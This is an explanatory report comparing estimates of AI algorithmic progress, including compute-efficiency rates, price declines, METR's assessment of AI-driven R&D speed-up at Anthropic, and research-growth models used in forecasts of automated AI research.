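A low k raises the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. If compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the yearly rise, and matching each unit of that rise would take more compute. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 gave such a low value and trusted that value less, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

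Other analyses of the data gave different rates. Estimating k from all the models at once lowers the frontier rate to 2.7× a year, but this probably attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute. A regression on compute and date gives 20× (95% interval 7× to 40×), but has trouble separating their effects. The team's direct search for models that used less compute gave rates from 2× to 400× a year across ten bands of capability, with a median of about 10×. Rates were fastest in the middle bands and only 2× in the two highest.

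Any single rate for these years may also average over a change of pace. When the team allowed the trend in frontier capability to change slope once, the change came in April 2024, with the rate rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so this is weak evidence by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds some support. It found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived on three of its four measures, but not on the fourth, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. An index made of different tests could therefore have shown a different rate of progress.

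### The cheapest model at each level

In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method and got the much higher figures mentioned earlier, 16× to 60× a year. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten tests into an index. For each of several index scores, he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the minimum compute for that score fell.

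The 16× is the median across the levels, and the 60× is a mean weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more. After considering other evidence, Scher's overall guess for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The rates for single score levels vary greatly. The compute needed fell about 17-fold a year for scores of at least 30, about 210-fold for scores of at least 25, and 30,000-fold for scores of at least 45. The trend line for that last level starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute or less, and methods almost certainly did not improve tenfold in that week. Without Grok 3, the rate for this level is still more than 3,000-fold a year.

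Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the joined-benchmark study, argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. Shah also suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both known for using a lot of compute, explained the high average. When Scher removed them, the weighted mean was 44× and the median was still 16×, and Shah withdrew that part of the criticism. The disagreement turned out to be fairly small. DeepSeek had reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and both predicted how far the minimum compute needed for that score would fall by September 2026. Scher's central forecast was a 20-fold fall and Shah's was about 13-fold. But Shah thought a forecast about index scores would overstate real progress, because developers increasingly train for such tests.

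The compute figures in Scher's analysis mostly exclude post-training, although the models' scores include its gains. Scher believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of these models, which would make the omission harmless. But if post-training grew from negligible compute to as much as pre-training over two years, the measured compute requirement would fall each year by a factor 1.4 times that of the true requirement.

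A higher running cost may also offset some of the saving in training. Scher compares two models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth as much compute to train and scored higher, a rate of progress of about 40× a year. But it reasons at length before answering. Each token costs about as much as the older model's, but Qwen3 uses so many more that it is more expensive to run. A measure based only on training compute leaves out this extra expense.

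### How a fivefold difference becomes 244 million

The earlier comparison of Grok 4 and GPT-5, where a fivefold saving in one month became a 244-million-fold saving per year, shows how badly this kind of estimate can go wrong. The two models were close in capability, at 2.51 and 2.65 on the joined scale. The arithmetic is correct, since raising a saving over m months to the power 12/m gives the yearly rate. But the estimate assumes that the whole fivefold saving came from discoveries made during that month. Training and testing a frontier model takes many months, so OpenAI must have settled on most of GPT-5's methods before xAI released Grok 4. The two companies had different methods and amounts of compute at the same time.

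To see how much this matters, suppose methods everywhere improve by a factor of g a year, and the developer of the later model is always s times as efficient as the developer of the earlier one. The measured rate is then

g × s^(12/m)

If g is 6, as in the joined-benchmark study's main estimate, one month of progress reduces the compute requirement by a factor of only 1.16. The rest of the fivefold reduction comes from a 4.3-fold difference between the developers. If the same two developers had released their models three months apart, the measured rate would be about 2,050× a year. With a twelve-month gap it would be 26×, and with a three-year gap about 10×, still well above the true 6×.

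Longer gaps therefore reduce the error, but frontier models since 2023 cover only a few years, and each test is useful for only part of that time. An error in the compute estimates has the same effect as a difference between developers. If Grok 4 had used three times as much compute as GPT-5, rather than five times as much, the one-month comparison would give about 530,000× a year.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

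The methods described so far mix two quantities. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the amount that better methods add to what the largest training runs can do. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the goal is possible, may have read how others reached it, and can train on a stronger model's output.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the sources of progress. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. Their formula, slightly simplified, is

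ln(score / (1 − score)) = β × log(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures whatever makes one developer consistently more efficient than another, and the remainder is specific to each model. The developer term partly addresses Whitfill's objection that earlier estimates treated all developers as equally skilled, but it cannot correct for a developer that becomes more skilled over time.

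Tenfold more compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or roughly 3.5× a year.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance to compute. The share is largest, at 88%, for GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period. Training compute for the best model in their data rose almost 5,000-fold, and they find that this growth could account for all of the improvement in the top score.

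That comparison starts from a weak model, Llama 2 70B. It was the best in the data for the first period, although OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 during the same months. At Epoch AI's rate of 5× a year, frontier training compute would grow only 25-fold in two years. On a logarithmic scale, a 5,000-fold increase in compute contributes 81% of the combined gain from compute and shared progress, while a 25-fold increase contributes 62%. In the joined-benchmark study, compute accounts for a little under half of the yearly rise at the frontier. Compute was clearly a major cause of frontier progress, but "80 to 90%" is probably too high for the companies already ahead in 2023.

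For modest capabilities, better methods mattered much more. In January 2023 a major developer's model needed about 10^23.1 FLOP to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after an adjustment for lucky guesses. Later models from major developers needed 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, though they don't show the results behind this figure. If these reductions took the whole period from January 2023 to March 2025, they correspond to about 6× and 60× a year.

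The study also estimated that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as much. Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, and the study's definition of "secret sauce" includes teacher models. Some of Microsoft's advantage may therefore come from compute used by another developer. When the study used a mathematics test instead, its estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11×, so the choice of test affects this method too.

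Models from the same company differed almost as much. With compute, date and developer accounted for, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, so the 4.3-fold difference in the Grok 4 example is not unusual.

This spread creates a problem for any method that looks for the model needing the least compute. Suppose efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 41-fold gap between those percentiles. The most efficient of 100 models would then typically need about a quarter as much compute as the most efficient of 10, even if methods had not improved. The number of published models grew quickly after 2023, so some of the fall that Scher measured, and some of the 8,000-fold reduction, could come from having more models to choose from.

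Confusing shared progress with catch-up progress can move a forecast by years. In the running invented example, with shared progress of 3.5× a year, the gap of seven orders of magnitude closes in 6.9 years. With a catch-up rate of 60× a year, it closes in 3.1. The catch-up rate would be wrong here because it applies to matching a system that already exists, and the forecast is about one that does not.

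### The price of running a model

Prices are easier to observe than training compute because companies have to publish them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. Earlier work found that the price per token fell by 10× to 1,000× a year. These figures overstate the saving for reasoning models, which use many more tokens to answer the same question.

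The team fitted a regression of price on performance and time, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. They then restricted the data to open models, which removes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins on prices. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should already keep its price near cost. They also divided by the fall in hardware costs to remove the effect of better chips.

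| Yearly fall in price for the same score | Graduate-level science | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| All good-value models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open models, after hardware (90% interval) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |

The hardware adjustment assumes that costs fall by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI analysis that the team cites is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean that costs fall by only 23%. With that figure, the results would be about 3.5× and 3.6×.

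The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the adjusted rate was 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for science, so the price of a given science score fell more slowly than hardware costs. They argue that the other models' developers had different aims, such as speed. Their argument is reasonable, but it means that 3× a year describes the best-value open models, not open models in general. Prices also fell faster for strong models than for weak ones, by 31× a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7× in the lowest.

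A fall in the price of a given score reflects progress in running models, which can differ from progress in training them. A developer can train a small model on far more text than usual, which costs more up front but makes the model cheaper to run. The price of a given score then falls while the training compute behind it rises. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3× to 18× a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

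### What people inside the companies say

Employees of the leading companies know their own training compute, so their figures could settle much of this, but they have published very few. Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is close to the rate of shared progress in the "secret sauce" study and well below Scher's catch-up rates. This is what one would expect if he meant progress at the frontier, but he published no data or uncertainty interval with his guess.

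The most detailed evidence from inside a company came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR interview staff and see data on training and compute, as well as scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was measured with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the joined-benchmark method. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

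METR's broader judgment was a speed-up of about 2×, plausibly between 1.3× and 3×, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though with great uncertainty. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic's own figure from public models had been 1.7×, so including unreleased models raised the estimate. Outsiders who see only released models may therefore be late to notice a change of pace.

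Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so a doubling of speed on this index means that the yearly growth factor of effective compute was squared, not that the yearly efficiency factor doubled. In the joined-benchmark study, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which methods contributed 0.297. If the total became 1.9 times as large and the contribution of compute stayed the same, methods would have to contribute 0.79 units, and the efficiency gain would go from 6× to about 110× a year. With the value of k from Llama 2 it would be about 44×, and with the value from Llama 3.1 about 1,700×. This range shows that even precise data on capabilities leave the rate of algorithmic progress very uncertain. None of these figures is an estimate for Anthropic, whose value of k is unknown.

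The public cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If so, the problem will be hard to fix, because publishing the information that would best explain the rate of progress could also speed up that progress.

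### The estimates side by side

Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he calls the evidence for it shoddy. Still, he thinks it unlikely to be a coincidence that several methods all point to progress of several times a year. He also cites a simple comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, and the newer model's much higher score on a general knowledge test implies progress of 2× to 5× a year.

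Multiplying 3× for pre-training by Anthropic's informal 3× for post-training gives 9×, close to Ho's guess. Ho does not derive his guess that way, and the two gains might overlap.

In the table, the yearly figures for the "secret sauce" study are conversions from its totals.

| Source | Quantity measured | Method | Period | Result | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed text-prediction score | Formula fitted to published models | 2012–2023 | 3× a year | 1.4× to 133× (90%) |
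| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, at the frontier | Effect of compute estimated within model families | 2023–2025 | 6× a year | 1× to 50× across families |
| Same study | Training compute for a given capability | Regression on compute and date | 2023–2025 | 20× a year | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same study | Training compute to match an earlier model | Cheapest models in each capability band | 2023–2025 | Median 10× a year | 2× to 400× across bands |
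| MIRI (Scher) | Training compute to match an earlier model | Lines through the cheapest models | 2023–2025 | Median 16×, weighted mean 60× a year | Overall guess 20×, 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute saved by progress that all developers share | Regression with developer effects | 2022–2025 | 7.5× in total, about 3.5× a year | None given |
| Same study | Compute for a modest score | Smallest model to reach it | 2023–2025 | 50× to 8,000× in total, about 6× to 60× a year | None given |
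| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, after hardware | Regression on prices of open models | April 2024–November 2025 | About 3× a year | 1.4× to 7.9× (90%, two tests) |
| Amodei | Algorithmic efficiency | Insider's guess | 2025 | About 4× a year | None given |
| Anthropic | Post-training efficiency | Informal estimate | Not stated | 3× a year | None given |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Training compute for a given capability, with post-training | Judgment from the literature | February 2026 | 10× a year | 2× to 50× (80%) |
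| The Indian Express, on METR | Growth of Anthropic's capability index | Comparison before and after October 2025 | To October 2026 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | 1.5 to 2.8 (95%) |

Papers from later in 2026 have mostly reused these numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the 6× estimate but assumes that effective compute grows only 10× a year in total, which it calls conservative. Those two figures would leave a factor of just 1.7 for cheaper hardware and higher spending combined. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) also takes the rate from existing studies, and notes that they still disagree by an order of magnitude.

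*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives the range as 3× to 60× a year. Catch-up progress is the relevant kind here, because the paper is about how soon dangerous capabilities will need little enough compute to train on small, unmonitored clusters of chips. If a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the requirement falls to 10^24 after about four years at 3× a year and after a little over one year at 60×.

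## Forecasts that derive the rate from research effort, or try to avoid it

AI companies were hiring and buying chips very quickly while this progress took place. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, and spending on compute has grown even faster. A forecaster who extends the past rate of algorithmic progress is assuming that this growth will continue. It can't continue for long, because at 2.3× a year, a company with 1,000 employees would have more than four million after ten years.

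The rate could also slow, because ideas tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the Kaplan rule, for example, are improvements that can be made only once. Or the rate could rise, because AI systems now do part of the research, so research effort can grow without new hiring. Some forecasters therefore estimate how progress responds to research effort and calculate the future rate from that. Others try to do without the rate by extending a trend in what AI can do.

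### The research growth law

Most models of the first kind use a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Tadepalli writes it as

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

In this model, technology improves at the rate dA/dt = δR^λA^(1−β), where A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the research makes progress 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7). The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth of technology:

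growth of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1, a research team of fixed size sees its percentage growth halve each time technology doubles. Keeping the growth steady requires more and more research, and the two growth rates must satisfy

β × growth of A = λ × growth of R

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research, so researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or β separately.

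Returns of 1 are the threshold for acceleration. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If returns are above 1, λ is larger than β, and each improvement speeds up the next even without more chips or people. If returns are below 1, the extra research from each improvement doesn't make up for the greater difficulty, and growth slows.

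For example, with λ at 1 and returns of 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes nine months, the formula reaches infinite efficiency in about two and a half years, so it must stop being accurate before then. With returns of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues call the first outcome self-sustaining acceleration. They point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of finding ideas could grow faster than the productivity of AI researchers.

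### Returns of 1.07

Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, estimated the returns in October 2026. He defined efficiency mainly by the compute needed to run, rather than train, a model at a fixed level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers a company's chips can support. The best estimate he found covers few models and a short period, so he averaged it with three others based on training. He stated the rates in log points, where a rate of g multiplies efficiency by e^g each year.

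| Source | What became more efficient | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Running open models, after hardware | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining | Training, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.09× | 1/6 |

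The weighted average is 0.92. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 log points, so the returns to research are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

These returns imply that efficiency growth would slow if hiring slowed. If staff growth fell to 0.43 log points a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to 0.46, or 1.6× a year, unless AI supplied the missing effort. In the invented example used throughout, the wait is 8 years at the original rate and 10.3 years at the lower one.

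Tadepalli's second condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, grows fast enough. Efficiency alone isn't enough in his model because research tasks complement each other, so the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up the rest. He estimated capability returns from the growth of METR's time horizon and data on how long tasks take. In his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, which gives returns of 3.45. That is well above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval (0.60 to 8.22) extends below it.

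The 60% comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had included tasks longer than one hour, the figure would have been about 30%. The capability returns would then be around 1.4, which still meets the condition.

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated draws. This is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The simulation is more useful for comparing the sources of uncertainty. Learning the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

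### Changing the numerator and the denominator

Replacing 0.92 with other published rates changes the conclusion. The last column of this table assumes that λ is 1 and that AI does all the research.

| Rate of efficiency progress | Log points a year | Returns to research | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only gains that do not depend on scale, 1.09× a year | 0.09 | 0.1 | About 380× |
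| Tadepalli's average, 2.5× | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.96× |
| Joined-benchmark study, 6× | 1.79 | 2.1 | 0.70× |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI, 10× | 2.30 | 2.7 | 0.65× |

At the lowest rate, progress would practically stop once companies stopped adding staff and compute, while at the highest it would accelerate sharply. The comparison is imperfect because the two fastest rates are for training compute, whereas Tadepalli's model requires a rate for running costs. The 0.09 rate may also be too low, because it spreads a 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012, and most of the improvements came after 2017. Spread over six years, the gain would give a rate of 0.16 and returns of about 0.2, still far below 1.

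Both extremes lie outside the simulation's usual range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points. Tadepalli set the width of that range by averaging the margins of error of his four sources, so disagreement between the sources did not widen it. However, a rough calculation that treats the four as rival answers, instead of averaging them, barely changes the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1, which stays a little over half.

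The estimated returns also depend on how research is measured. Tadepalli's main estimate counts only staff. Counting compute for experiments as well raises research growth to about 1.15 log points a year and lowers the estimate to 0.8. Using research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew only about 23% a year, would raise the estimate to 4.4. Tadepalli's simulation leaves out the sector-wide figure, which is partly why research growth seems to contribute much less uncertainty than efficiency does.

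The two rates also come from different periods, although the steady-growth formula requires them to come from the same one. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates go back to 2012.

Earlier estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Tadepalli lists 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, each with a wide interval. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also uses computer vision and has a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI research is already fully automated, whereas Tadepalli's conditions concern how fast automation proceeds.

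Cunningham and colleagues, writing six weeks before Tadepalli, calibrated the feedback loop differently and got a value below the threshold. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain in models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimated that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, although they think it has been rising.

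In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the index's rise at 15 points a year. At that pace, research productivity grows about eightfold a year if each point adds 15%, and about 3.6-fold if each point adds 9%. Cunningham and colleagues' evidence has the same gap as Tadepalli's, and they list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns.

### The AI Futures Model

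The AI Futures Project released its model in December 2025 to forecast when AI will automate coding and then the rest of AI research. In the model, research effort depends on coding labour from human engineers and AI systems, on compute for experiments, and on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort raises software efficiency, but each gain takes more effort than the last. Software efficiency raises effective compute, which determines how good AI becomes at coding and research in the next step. In most simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

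The model starts from a present rate of progress, which its developers obtain by matching the growth of effective compute to the observed growth of capabilities. Early versions assumed that people working without AI would have produced the same rate. In August 2026 the developers dropped this assumption because they thought AI was already speeding up the research.

The old assumption underestimated the growth of effective compute, which surprisingly made the forecast date earlier. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. Each order of magnitude then brings two doublings, so a target 12 doublings away requires six orders and takes four years. A forecaster who believes effective compute grows by only one order a year will conclude that each order brings three doublings, so the target requires only four orders. If the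 forecaster's model then simulates growth at the true rate of 1.5 orders a year, it reaches the target in 2.7 years.

The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's previous model had put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028. The December model made the date three to five years later, mainly because the developers changed how they modelled the automation of research, and less because of new evidence about AI. The developers' median dates then became earlier during 2026.

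| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. New models and a revised set of tests had led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old pace and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at that pace.

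In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2× that month, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20×. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

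The present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found only 1.04× to 1.2×, although METR thought people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4× in April. The same calculation gives a date in 2030 if the uplift is 1.04×.

The new method and another based on company revenue gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method, which the authors found somewhat reassuring. This agreement is limited evidence because they chose many of the inputs by judgment. None of the changes in April or August came from a better measurement of algorithmic progress.

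### A surprise in November

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger change. METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (about 2^0.8). In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

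All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would reach this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, when automated researchers alone were worth more to it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When the authors kept only simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave a later date, because those simulations improved more slowly.

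We can use the growth law to roughly estimate how much extra research a 1.7-fold speed-up requires. If compute contributed no more than before, methods must have contributed 2.3 times as much, based on the joined-benchmark study's split between the two. If λ is 0.7, an invented value, that requires 3.3 times as much research effort.

Evidence on whether AI multiplied research effort that much is weak. In July, Kwa (2026), of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model put their own productivity gain at around 12×, according to The Indian Express. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, because employees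 gave them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

The speed-up could also be smaller. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls from 1.9× to 1.4× when it includes models from all developers. AI's share would then be about 1.3×. Infobae reports that METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their change of view, so their new dates depend heavily on a guess about what caused the speed-up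 at one company.

### Extending a capability trend

A forecaster can avoid most of these estimates by plotting AI's capabilities against time and extending the line. METR's time horizon is the usual choice. According to Tadepalli's summary of METR's data, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023. Ten more doublings would take 3.6 years at the faster pace and 5.4 years at the slower one.

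The rate of algorithmic progress does not appear in this calculation because it cancels out. Suppose the horizon doubles d times a year and effective compute grows by G orders of magnitude a year. Each order of magnitude brings d/G doublings, so N doublings require N × G/d orders of magnitude. Dividing by G gives N/d years, whatever G is. Overestimating the algorithmic rate makes the target look further away in effective compute, but it makes progress towards the target look faster by the same factor.

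The rate no longer cancels out if the forecaster expects compute to grow at a different pace. If training compute stopped growing, further progress would have to come from better methods, so the forecaster would need to know how much of the past trend came from methods. Tadepalli combined the rate of about 3.5× a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker with growth in training compute of 4.5× a year, and attributed 1.27/(1.27 + ln 4.5), or 46%, of the trend to algorithms. The interval around their rate implies a share between 31% and 71%.

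| Training compute | Share of the trend due to algorithms | Doubling time of the horizon | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing at 4.5× a year | Any | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| Stops growing | 71% | 185 days | 5.1 years |
| Stops growing | 46% | 285 days | 7.8 years |
| Stops growing | 31% | 423 days | 11.6 years |

These figures assume that methods keep improving at the old pace. They would probably improve more slowly if companies could not expand their experiments.

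Whitfill and colleagues also calculated the 46% share from a slower trend than the one in the table, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. Repeating their subtraction with a doubling time of 131 days and the same returns to compute, 0.45, implies that effective compute grows about 73-fold a year. Training compute accounts for 4.5× of that, which leaves 16× for algorithms, or 65% of the trend on a logarithmic scale. With that share, ten doublings on fixed compute take 5.5 years instead of 7.8. The discrepancy also affects Tadepalli's capability returns, because he multiplies the faster trend by the 46% share.

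The faster trend may not last, however. Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated found that a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep, fitted most measures best. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. If part of the faster progress came from companies expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, that part should fade once such training takes up a large share of their compute.

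Forecasting a date from a trend also requires an endpoint. In their August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether it would be finite. People also disagree about how much faster than exponentially the horizon should grow as effective compute increases. The three added the uplift and revenue methods partly for these reasons.

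### Training compute as a missing input

In the growth law, the rate of progress depends on research and existing technology but not on training compute. If some methods become more valuable in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, then part of the measured progress came from growing compute. A forecaster who credits all of it to research will overestimate what research can do when compute is fixed.

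Their comparison with LSTMs shows roughly how large the error is. Growing compute alone added 63% a year to a fixed design's gain, or 0.49 log points. Ho and colleagues measured total progress of 0.99 log points, which gives returns of 1.15 with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. Subtracting 0.49 from that progress lowers the returns to about 0.6. This is only an illustration, since the 0.49 comes from extrapolated curves, but a correction this large would turn acceleration into a slowdown.

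Using the cost of running a model instead of the cost of training it doesn't avoid the problem, because developers can trade one for the other. Tadepalli cites an estimate that one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute can save about one order of magnitude in running costs. If developers used all the growth in training compute this way, running costs would fall by 2.1× to 4.5× a year, a range that includes Tadepalli's preferred estimate of 3.2×. They certainly don't, but nobody has measured how much of the growth they do use this way.

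Tadepalli acknowledges that his model cannot show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would prevent self-sustaining acceleration. The model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour. He includes the estimate of 0.09, which leaves out scale-dependent gains, but gives it a weight of only one-sixth.

A related problem is that a company that discovers a better training method benefits fully only after it has trained a new model, which takes time and compute. The AI Futures Project responded to this delay in August by explicitly simulating the training run of the leading model. The change made simulated progress after the Automated Coder somewhat slower, and it lets the project estimate the effect of policies that restrict compute. It does not address how much new methods gain from scale.

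Another reply is that researchers might turn to other methods if compute stopped growing, which is called directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues raised this possibility, but they also list the fact that algorithmic progress has historically depended on compute as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute gives the reply some support. But Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if that growth stopped.

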